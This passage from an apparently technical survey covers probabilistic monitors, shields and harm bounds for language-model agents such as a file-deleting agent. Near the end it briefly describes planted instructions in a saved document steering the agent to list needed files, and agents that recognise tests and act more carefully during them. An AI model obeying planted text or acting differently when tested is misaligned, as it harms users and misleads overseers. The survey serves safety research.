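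A confidence sequence does better by giving a range for every sample size, with the stated confidence that all the ranges are right at once. The estimate after 101 drafts is nearly the same as the one after 100, so the method doesn't have to allow for error at each check as if it were a new experiment. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard models, with queries about probabilities. Their best method tests the expected value of the next state directly instead of estimating each transition. On average it needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, whereas the earlier method that was sound in theory needed 50 times as many, even after they fixed a bug in it.

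These savings make a valid range easier to obtain, but the range still covers only sampling error. No amount of data would remove bias from merged states or errors from a change in the agent after the tests.

### Choosing a cautious theory instead

Bayesian statistics offers another way to handle unknown probabilities. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible value a weight before any data arrive, and updates those weights with the data to produce a posterior. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman et al., 2025) presents a framework that can estimate a model's parameters this way, or from frequencies alone, before passing the model to a checker. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) applies Bayesian updating to whole theories of how the world works, and uses it to bound the probability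 that a proposed action causes harm.

They use the most pessimistic theory among those that the data still support. Averaging over theories can hide a danger, because the average looks safe when the correct theory predicts harm but most plausible theories don't. Using the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe but useless, since some theory will predict harm from almost any action.

To define that group, rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory belongs to the group if its own weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. The theorem says that if α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

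true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the group.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which does not rise on average as data arrive. A non-negative quantity that does not rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δw. The combined weight of any set of theories is at most 1, so a theory whose weight stays above α is always in the group, and the maximum over the group covers it. Like a confidence sequence, the result holds at all times simultaneously, and it doesn't require the observations to be independent.

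Suppose there are four theories about the file-deleting agent, with bad-plan rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each has a prior weight of 0.25. After 5 bad plans in 50 drafts, the posterior weights are:

| Rate of bad plans | Posterior weight | In the group for α = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.234 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.659 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | No |

With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. The bound on the next plan's harm probability is therefore 0.2, while the posterior average is 0.099. A weaker version of the theorem multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, takes the largest product and divides it by δw. Here that gives 5.3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

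The paper has a separate result for independent observations, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, so you can't tell from the result alone whether the bound holds yet.

All these results require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight, and the list to be finite or countable. If the agent's real rate is 0.25, the example has no guarantee. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but lowers w. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, α must be below 0.00005, so the group includes theories that the data have made very improbable.

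Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options. Each option's average reward depends on ten yes-or-no features and on a hidden list of which features count, so there are 1,024 theories. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but a reward above a set threshold causes an explosion and ends it. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 games, a small α made the guardrail block almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few options and the agent often died. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

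The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1,024. For larger values of α, the bound held in practice much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe options. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of options with a true explosion probability of 0.5, which are the ones a guardrail most needs to catch.

Limiting the risk of each action is also different from limiting the risk of the whole run. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let many agents die when the limit was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. To bound the expected harm of a session, a designer must add up the risk over all its actions and multiply by the size of the loss. A worst-case query on an interval MDP adds up the risk and covers every user, but it needs a model small enough to solve.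 The guardrail doesn't need a list of states, but computing the posterior over realistic theories is still an open problem.

Both approaches depend on records of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories: in one, the data show whether harm occurred, and in the other, they show only whether someone recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the two theories. If users of the file-deleting agent report only half of the bad deletions, 5 reports in 50 drafts suggest a true rate of 0.2, not 0.1. The range computed from the reports will be too low however many drafts the analyst collects.

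## What has been tried on language-model agents?

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model decides what to do next and calls software tools to do it. Since 2025, several groups have built probabilistic models of these agents and computed the chance that an agent leaves a stove unattended, runs a taxi out of fuel or leaks a confidential file. None has computed the worst-case expected harm over a user's interventions. How close each group comes to doing so depends mainly on which choices its model leaves open.

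### AgentGuard: the agent's tools are left open

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns an MDP while an agent works. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. Each time the agent uses a tool, the logging call records the old state, the tool and the new state. A background process counts these transitions, turns the counts into probabilities, writes the MDP in PRISM's language and passes it to Storm. If a result from Storm crosses a threshold, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

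The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a language-model agent from 2024 that fixes software bugs. It has 14 tools for tasks such as searching the code or writing a fix. The hand-written states follow the stages of the job: understanding the bug, collecting information, trying a fix, and ending in success or failure. Koohestani suggests using Storm to compute the highest probability of a successful fix, the lowest expected number of cycles until the job ends, and the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix.

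All three queries consider every way the agent could choose its tools, but the logs record how often it actually makes each choice. In the paper's example, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose searching leads to a fix with probability 0.4 and looking for similar calls with probability 0.8. The agent's actual chance of a fix is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, but the maximum is 0.8. Koohestani treats the maximum as a prediction of how likely a fix is, but it is the best that any agent could do with these tools. Similarly, a high minimum number of cycles is a useful warning, because no choice of tools would finish the job sooner, but a low minimum doesn't rule out an agent that takes many more cycles than necessary.

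Gross and Spieker (2024) measured this gap in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using agents that learn by trial and error and contain no language model. In a game with two moving obstacles to avoid, the trained agent collides with one in fewer than 100 steps with probability 0.84, but the maximum over all its possible actions is 1. In another game, a trained agent gets a chicken across a busy road with probability 0.7, and the maximum is again 1. The maximum over an agent's actions is therefore a safe but loose bound on harm, and it overestimates success.

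The same software could compute a maximum over users if the developer logged different things. One example is the file-deleting agent without revisions, using the earlier logs of 1,000 plans in which users approved every good plan and 20 of the 100 bad ones. If the developer logs the agent's tools as actions, the user's answer becomes a random outcome, and the expected harm is 20 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.2 per job. If the developer logs "approve" and "cancel" as actions and keeps good and bad plans as separate states, the maximum is taken over users, and the worst user approves all 100 bad plans, which gives 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 1. The developer would also need to define scores for harm. The paper's example scores measure progress, with 3 points for passing a new test and −5 for breaking something that worked, so progress could cancel out harm in the total.

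Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept. The paper names no language model and reports no measurements of AgentGuard's accuracy, speed or effect on the agent. Koohestani warns that rechecking the whole probabilistic model after each update could become slow for complex agents.

### ProbGuard: nothing is left open

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025, revised 2026) uses a Markov chain instead of an MDP. Each state records only which statements taken from the safety rule are true. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on, the statements are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed".

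The program counts transitions between these states in recorded runs, then applies Laplace smoothing by adding 1 to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up PRISM's results for the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

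Users affect the chain only through the recorded runs, which mix together whatever those users asked for. In a chain built from the logs above, a bad plan under review has a 0.8 chance of ending safely because past users cancelled four out of five such plans, but the true chance is 0 for a user who approves everything.

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that is now well behind the best models. The agent worked through simulated tasks with and without the monitor:

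| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule prevented most unsafe runs, but at least 86% of runs under it ended with neither an unsafe event nor a finished task. Warnings worked better than halting at a threshold of 0.5 on both measures. Even so, 14.07% of runs were unsafe at a threshold of 0.9, which is meant to trigger a response whenever the predicted risk is above 10%. The warning is only text in the prompt, so the agent can ignore it or respond badly.

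Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. On drives in which nothing went wrong, the monitor raised false alarms in 0% of drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest warning they report came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold of 0.7. At 0.3, warnings in the seven test scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest of these warnings would arrive too late.

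### Thirty runs, when the guarantee needs hundreds

Wang and Wei built each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculated that a PAC guarantee with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household chain, depending on how strongly the chain magnifies small errors in its transition probabilities.

The same guarantee is impractical for the driving chains because the magnification is too strong. The car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the estimated chance of leaving that state has a large effect over a whole drive. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property that the monitor checks, needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

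The lower figure matches the standard sample-size formula for a single probability. With 30 runs, the same formula allows an error of 0.25, so an estimated 0.9 chance of staying safe could be 0.65. That error is larger than the difference between the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. It does not affect the measured reductions in unsafe runs, but the thresholds are better read as settings from lenient to strict than as probabilities. Wang and Wei say they were testing whether the warnings are useful with little data, not trying to certify the chains.

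More runs would not fix a chain whose states leave out something important. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In half of all tasks, the user is about to send the robot to fetch a parcel, and the robot then leaves the stove unattended for too long with probability 0.4. In the other half, it stays in the kitchen. The three statements don't record the user's request, so the chain gives a 0.8 chance of staying safe in both cases, however many runs it is built from. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor does nothing, although the true chance is only 0.6 when there is a parcel to fetch.

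Wang and Wei acknowledge this limitation. Their guarantee assumes that the agent's future depends only on the current abstract state, and it covers errors from sampling but not from a poor choice of statements. This problem is serious for a harm bound because the user may control the missing fact.

### Asking a language model what it would do in every state

An analyst who already has an MDP of the agent's surroundings can ask the language model what it would do in each state instead of learning its behaviour from logs. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their program describes the initial state in a prompt and asks the language model for an action. It then adds the states that this action can lead to, asks again in each of those, and continues until it has covered every state the agent can reach. The result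 is a Markov chain, from which Storm computes the probability of failure without sampling error.

In the tests, five small open models from families released between 2023 and 2025 had to drive a taxi to a petrol station before it ran out of fuel, cross a slippery frozen lake without falling through a hole, and trade shares without going bankrupt. For comparison, the last column gives the results of agents trained on each task by trial and error.

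| Probability of failure | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3n | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls into the water | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Goes bankrupt | Timed out | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the zero probabilities of harm are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Mistral's agent never falls into the water because it can reach only four squares of the lake, and the goal is at least six moves away. Its chain has 4 states and 10 transitions, which is what an agent that always heads for the top edge would produce. DeepSeek's taxi never runs out of fuel, but DeepSeek gave two invalid answers, which the program handled with a fallback. A low probability of harm therefore needs to be read together with how often the agent completes the task.

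Running the language models takes most of the time. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states of the trading task, or about one second per state. At that rate, a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek's model, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

The method works only for agents without memory, whose choices depend on the current state alone. A typical language-model agent also has the conversation so far in its prompt. Including the conversation in the state would create far more states than anyone could query.

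The program also fixes the random seed so that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which can change the result. With a fixed seed, the file-deleting agent would draft the same plan every time. The worst case would be 0 if that plan is good and 10 if it is bad, but the true value is 1 when users can only approve or cancel. Gross and Spieker had already found that keeping a single fixed choice can be misleading in a climbing game. The probability of a collision was 0 when they kept only the trained agent's most likely action in each state, but 1 when they included all its actions with their real probabilities.

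None of the three tasks involves a user, but the method could include one. The program would query the language model only in states where the agent acts and leave the user's choices open. Storm would then receive an MDP and could maximise over those choices.

### Policies that a language model writes in advance

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, avoids repeated queries to a language model by having it write a small neural network that makes all the decisions. The language model receives the PRISM file, a description of the task and the property to satisfy, and outputs the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the network makes wrong choices on a list of states with known best actions, the language model can edit the weights. Storm then checks whether the network's behaviour satisfies the property.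 If it doesn't, the language model receives the result and tries again.

This November 2026 paper used two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the frozen lake, a share-trading task and a taxi with two jobs to complete. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the best possible probability of success on the first attempt. That probability is 0.822 on the frozen lake, where four of the five models from the 2025 study fell into the water at least 96% of the time. The difference is only partly due to the newer models, because they also had the full PRISM file and could plan for the whole task at once.

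The checks found failures that other tests missed. Gross required that the taxi never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger before finishing both jobs. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the listed states. After the language model edited the weights, that share rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement dropped to 0 because the few remaining mistakes were in states that mattered to the requirement. Storm detected the failure, and one more round of editing fixed it.

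A guarantee for one task did not always carry over to a slightly longer one. Gross took six networks that always completed two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four always completed the third job and two never did.

The network is deterministic and doesn't change after the check, so Storm verifies exactly what runs. But the networks are small, with at most two layers of 32 neurons, and the largest model has 16,496 states. The method suits an agent that picks from a short list of actions, and it is hard to see how it would extend to one that has to read files and write a deletion plan. These tasks have no user either.

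### Bounding a leak when tool errors are related

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities describe a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*). Given what the agent has done so far, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a security policy, and blocks the call if the bound is too high. The method doesn't assume how errors by different tools are related, so it takes the maximum over all the possible relationships.

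In their example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file a, combines the result with file b and sends it to an outside company. File a contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction fails.

If these three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But they may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that file a contains, for instance. To allow for every possibility, the method gives an unknown probability μ(x) to each combination x of true and false facts and solves a linear program:

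maximise Σ μ(x) over all x in which the outgoing file is sensitive

subject to μ(x) ≥ 0, Σ μ(x) = 1, and the known probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

Combinations that contradict the rules, such as a clean outgoing file when b is sensitive, must have probability 0. The worst-case risk is 0.3. In this case, the redaction fails only when a is sensitive and b is not, which contributes 0.1, so the two sources of leaks don't overlap. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this file, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

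The probabilities come from classifiers and tests. For the redaction tool, the researchers suggest using a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure probability. If the tool had failed in 5 of 50 tests, the limit would be 0.199 and the bound on the probability of a leak would rise to 0.399.

### A faster calculation that stays on the safe side

The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so the linear program soon becomes too slow to run before every tool call. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. These probabilities are enough to express the rules, because they can rewrite any policy so that each fact depends on at most two others. For example, the probability that the combined file is sensitive equals the sum of the probabilities that each of its two parts is sensitive, minus the probability that both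 are.

They arrange these numbers in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, which holds for every real probability distribution. The maximum over all such matrices therefore can't be below the true worst case, but it can be above it, because some of the matrices don't correspond to any real distribution. For example, two events with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 can occur together with probability at most 0.1, but the matrix condition for those two events alone allows 0.18. In return, the problem is far smaller. With 40 facts, the matrix has 861 different entries, while the linear program has about a trillion combinations.

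The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, at risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. In five of the six comparisons it blocked nothing else, and in the sixth 98.3% of its blocks were correct. Calculations took an average of 0.2 seconds for the shell commands and 0.3 seconds for the agent runs. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the risky shell sequences at the limit of 0.2.

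Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. When the researchers specified that all the input files tend to be sensitive together, 39% of the blocks in the simulation at the limit of 0.2 were unnecessary under the independence assumption, compared with 2% under the researchers' method.

The fast calculation agrees closely with the exact one on small problems, but these results don't show how many leaks the monitor would prevent. The researchers generated the classifier outputs and redaction failure rates at random, and left out cases with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow. They also worked from existing sequences of actions and didn't name a language model.

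On long runs, the bound can rise to 1 and stop being useful. Suppose an agent combines ten files, each sensitive with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.65 if the files are independent, but it could be as high as 1 if exactly one file is always sensitive. Expected harm is easier to bound. If each sensitive file adds 10 units of harm, the expected total is 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 whether or not the files are independent, because expected values add. Dependence still matters when harm requires two events to occur together, such as a sensitive file and a failed redaction.

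### What if the user can see the errors?

The monitor checks every tool call regardless of who asked for it, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly allow for malicious users. But they assume that tool failures occur independently of what an attacker does. They say this could be justified if the tools receive input only from trusted sources, or if the tools are robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave it to others to test whether either condition holds in practice.

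Besides attacks on the tools, the assumption excludes users who selectively approve bad plans. Suppose the file-deleting agent had a monitor of this kind, which treats a bad plan as an error with probability 0.1. Each time the user approves a plan, the monitor computes a 0.1 risk of a bad deletion, or an expected harm of 1. The worst-case user, who waits for a bad plan and then approves it, still causes 10 units of harm. This user changes which draft goes ahead, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. An MDP that leaves the user's decisions open covers this case, while a bound on each action with a fixed error rate does not.

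### Has anyone bounded expected harm over users?

The systems compare as follows:

| Work | What it models | What the maximum ranges over | What it computes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koohestani | An MDP learned from tool calls | The agent's tool choices | Chance of success, expected number of cycles | Not named |
| Wang and Wei | A Markov chain learned from recorded runs | Nothing | Chance of staying safe | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
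| Gross and colleagues | A given MDP in which a language model acts | Nothing | Chance of failure | Five small open models (2023–2025) |
| Gross | A given MDP in which a small network acts | Nothing | Chance of meeting a requirement | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | The actions so far and possible tool errors | Relationships between errors | Highest chance of a policy violation | Not named |

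None of these results is a bound on expected harm. Multiplying a probability by the size of the loss gives such a bound if the loss can happen only once and always has the same size. That bound would still apply only to the users in the recorded runs, to a task without users, or to users who can't react to the agent's mistakes.

A wider review, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), covered 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It found only one that uses a probabilistic model, ProbGuard, and mentions AgentGuard as another from outside its selection. It lists probabilistic checking of agents' plans as one of ten open problems.

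VeriPlan, a tool that checks everyday plans written by a language model against rules set by the user, also uses PRISM. Dantas and colleagues class VeriPlan with methods based on temporal logic. It checks whether a plan follows the rules, not how much harm to expect from it.

The review also gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence on ProbGuard's early warnings, because that evidence comes from one study in two narrow settings. With warnings, the household agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, which is 80.4% of its completion rate without monitoring. The review mistakenly reports 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

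Two searches for newer papers found no calculation of worst-case expected harm over user interventions either. This is limited evidence that none exists, because relevant work is easy to miss. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their own search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers, including AgentGuard, that were already available in May but that their first search had missed.

Existing software could already calculate worst-case expected harm for a small model. AgentGuard learns an MDP and sends it to Storm, so a developer could log the user's buttons as actions, replace the progress scores with harm scores and have Storm compute the highest expected total. But AgentGuard uses the observed frequencies with no margin for sampling error, so if the logs happened to contain no bad plans, the calculated worst-case harm would be 0.

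## What must hold for the bound to cover a deployed agent?

Suppose a developer limits the file-deleting agent to two revisions and computes a worst-case expected harm of 2.71. This bound applies to the deployed agent only if five conditions hold. Software can enforce some of them, but the developer can only keep checking the others.

| Condition | How to enforce or check it | What can still break it |
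|---|---|---|
| The agent takes only modelled actions | Let it call only a fixed list of narrow tools | A general tool, such as a command line |
| Users intervene only in modelled ways | Set limits on the server | Restarting the job to reset a limit |
| The recorded state is correct | Recheck the files just before deletion | Delays, and changes by other people |
| The probabilities still hold | Repeat tests after each change and watch error rates | Attackers, new tasks, agents that recognise tests |
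| All relevant harm has a cost | Compare complaints and incidents with the list of costs | Harm that nobody reports |

No condition holds perfectly, so it helps to know what a failure costs. Suppose a run follows the model until something unmodelled happens. If this happens in at most a share ε of runs, whatever the user does, and adds at most L units of harm, then

expected harm ≤ B + εL,

where B is the bound from the model. With B = 2.71, one departure in a thousand runs and a possible loss of 10,000 units, the limit is 12.71, and most of it comes from outside the model. An attacker who knows how to cause the departure can raise ε to 1.

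### Limiting what the agent and its users can do

A tool allow-list names the tools an agent may call, and the software that runs the tools rejects every other call. This check has to run outside the language model, which can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Each tool also has to be as narrow as the matching action in the probabilistic model. An agent with a tool that runs any shell command can do almost anything. If the deletion tool accepts only the number of an approved plan, the agent can't delete files that the user never saw.

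Before release, a developer can also check whether an agent can reach a dangerous tool, such as a deletion tool, without human review. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent's workflow from four common software frameworks and turns it into a graph of steps. The program removes every review step and searches from the start. If it can still reach the tool, some path avoids review. The check takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

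The researchers tested the program on 18 workflows of their own, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. This shows that the program can detect the fault, but it doesn't measure how common the fault is. Some frameworks let a workflow change while the agent runs, so the result stays valid only if the developer blocks such changes or repeats the check after each one.

Limits on users work the same way. If the server refuses a third revision, the model's assumption holds, and the bound of 2.71 no longer depends on how patient users are. But if a user can cancel and start again, the limit applies only to each job, and ten jobs can do 27.1 units of expected harm. To bound the expected harm one person can cause in a day, a developer has to count drafts per person rather than per job.

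### Keeping the recorded state correct

A good plan can turn bad while it waits for approval. Suppose that in 5% of jobs with good plans, a colleague starts using a listed file between the review and the deletion. If the user can only approve or cancel, the worst case rises from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. Just before it deletes anything, the agent can check whether a listed file has changed since the review, which avoids most of this increase. Locking the files during the check prevents the rest.

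Self-driving cars have a similar problem because their sensors report where a pedestrian was a moment ago. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields, programs that block dangerous actions, to work with delayed observations.

### Blocking risky actions with a shield

An allow-list treats a tool the same way in every situation, whereas a shield can allow an action in one state and block it in another. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for agents that learn by trial and error in an uncertain environment. It works in three steps:

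1. Build an MDP that contains only what matters for safety, and mark the unsafe states.
2. For each action a in each state s, use a model checker to compute val(s, a), the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state after a, assuming the safest choices from then on.
3. Let opt(s) be the smallest of these values in s. Allow a if δ × val(s, a) ≤ opt(s), and block it otherwise.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest available risk, and at 0 it blocks nothing. The model checker computes the risk values in advance, so the running agent only needs to look them up.

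The researchers tested the shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, cut the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead. During training, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in the smallest maze, with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% in a larger one with three. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

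These improvements are in average performance and don't bound the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of shield guarantees no such bound, because it evaluates each step as if the agent will be careful later. For example, an agent in the ten-folder session without revisions might be able to either delete files, with a 0.1 chance of a bad deletion each time, or archive them safely. The rule above blocks every deletion, because the lowest available risk is 0. A variant that allows up to 0.1 of extra risk at each step permits all ten deletions, which gives a 0.65 chance of at least one bad deletion.

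### Shields that keep to a limit

The fix is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows an action only if the average budget left afterwards, under the worst probabilities in the model's ranges, is no larger than the current budget. Each next state must get enough budget to cover the lowest risk achievable from there.

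Suppose the limit for the ten-folder session is 0.2. A bad deletion uses a budget of 1, so after the first deletion the budget v for the good outcome satisfies

0.1 × 1 + 0.9v = 0.2,

which gives v = 0.111. A second deletion leaves 0.012. That is too little for a third, so the agent archives the other eight folders. The total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The confidence ranges matter as well as the budget. In tests on small simulated environments, shields built from plain estimates of the probabilities often broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. Shields built from 95% confidence ranges stayed within it, but with too little data the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

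A shield that keeps the probability of a loss within a limit must also block some safe agents. Heck and colleagues prove this with a simple case. An agent goes to one of two folders with equal probability, and in either one it can take an action that is certain to cause a loss. The limit is 0.5, so an agent meets it if it would cause a loss in only one folder, but not if it would do so in both. The shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the other folder, so it has to block the action in at least one of them. It therefore interferes with an agent that would have caused a loss only in that folder and so met the limit.

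The shields proposed by Heck and colleagues start strict and gradually allow more, based on what the agent tries to do. On a small grid with a limit of 0.1, one such shield allowed 20% of a reckless agent's choices, compared with 2% for a shield that permits only the safest actions. The updates must wait until a run ends. Heck and colleagues show that updating after every step can let an unsafe agent through, even if each version of the shield is safe on its own.

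When an agent has users, Step 2 assumes that the user also makes the safest choices, so showing the user a bad plan appears to carry no risk. The shield should instead use the value of the stochastic game between agent and user. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list shields for such games as future work.

Each of these shields depends on its model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a strong assumption that the designer knows the probabilities relevant to safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) say in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can't prevent harm from something its model leaves out. For example, if the model doesn't represent whether a file is the only copy, the shield treats deleting the only copy like any other deletion.

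### What changes after release

A new version of the language model can draft bad plans at a different rate, so the developer has to test it from scratch. Suppose 500 of 5,000 drafts from the old version were bad, which gives a bound of 3.12. If 5 of the new version's first 50 drafts are bad, the rate is the same, but the bound is 6.16 because the sample is smaller. A developer who wants to keep the old bound has to keep using the old version until the new tests are done.

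New tasks cause the same problem, even without an update. If people start using the agent to clear shared mailboxes, tests on shared drives no longer represent its work. The developer can watch for this by having someone judge a sample of plans, but detection is slow when the sample is small. Suppose an alarm goes off at 19 or more bad plans in a batch of 100. At a true rate of 11.7%, the top of the developer's range, about 2% of batches trigger it by chance. If the true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, more than a third of batches still don't trigger it.

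An attacker who can save a document to the drive can hide instructions in it that lead the agent to list files people need. The rate of bad plans on that drive could then be close to 1, even if it was low in testing, and the worst case would return to about 10. The cautious remedy is to treat text from untrusted people as an open choice in the model, like the user's decisions.

Memory across sessions breaks the assumption that every job starts in the same state. An agent might note that one user never objects to long plans and write longer ones for that user from then on. The developer can erase the memory before each job or add it to the state.

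Test results are also misleading if the agent recognises the tests, as language models sometimes can, and behaves differently. Testing 5,000 drafts gives a narrow confidence range, but that range is around the wrong number if the agent is more careful during tests. It is safer to check plans from real jobs before the agent carries them out, and to choose which plans to check only after the agent has written them, so that it can't prepare for the check.

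### Can past behaviour predict an agent in a new setting?

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, always picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, and has correct beliefs about what each decision does in the environment where it was observed. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not its internal model.

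Now suppose somebody fixes one feature of the environment at a value z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d is better under every internal model that fits the data. For utilities Y between 0 and 1 and an agent with no other information, the condition is

E[Y | z, d] P(z | d) − ( E[Y | z, d*] P(z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*) ) > 0.

The first term is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d, and the bracket is the highest it could expect from d*. The data give no direct evidence about what would have happened in the other runs if the feature had been z, so the formula counts them as 0 for d and 1 for d*.

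Suppose the file agent can archive or delete, and the company is about to switch off all backups. In past runs without a backup, archiving had an average utility of 0.9 and deleting 0.2. If 90% of past runs had no backup, the left side is 0.81 − (0.18 + 0.1) = 0.53, so the observer can be sure the agent won't delete. If only 5% had no backup, the left side is 0.045 − (0.01 + 0.95) = −0.915, and the observer can't rule out either decision. The condition is exact because whenever it fails for every alternative d, some internal model fits all the data and still makes d* the better choice.

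The formula also applies to an agent that recognises tests. Let z mean "this is real use". If nearly all the observed runs are tests, P(z | d) is close to 0. The left side is then close to −1, its lowest possible value, so the tests rule out nothing.

Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision it might make. Data from several environments help predict its decisions, and data on what the agent will see in the new environment can also help. An agent is harder to predict if its real goal differs from the utility people measured.

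These theorems limit what anyone can infer from behaviour alone. They don't apply to a bound that holds whatever the agent chooses, because such a bound doesn't depend on predicting its choices. The bound is looser as a result, unless a shield or an allow-list removes the worst choices.

### Can anyone build a good enough model?

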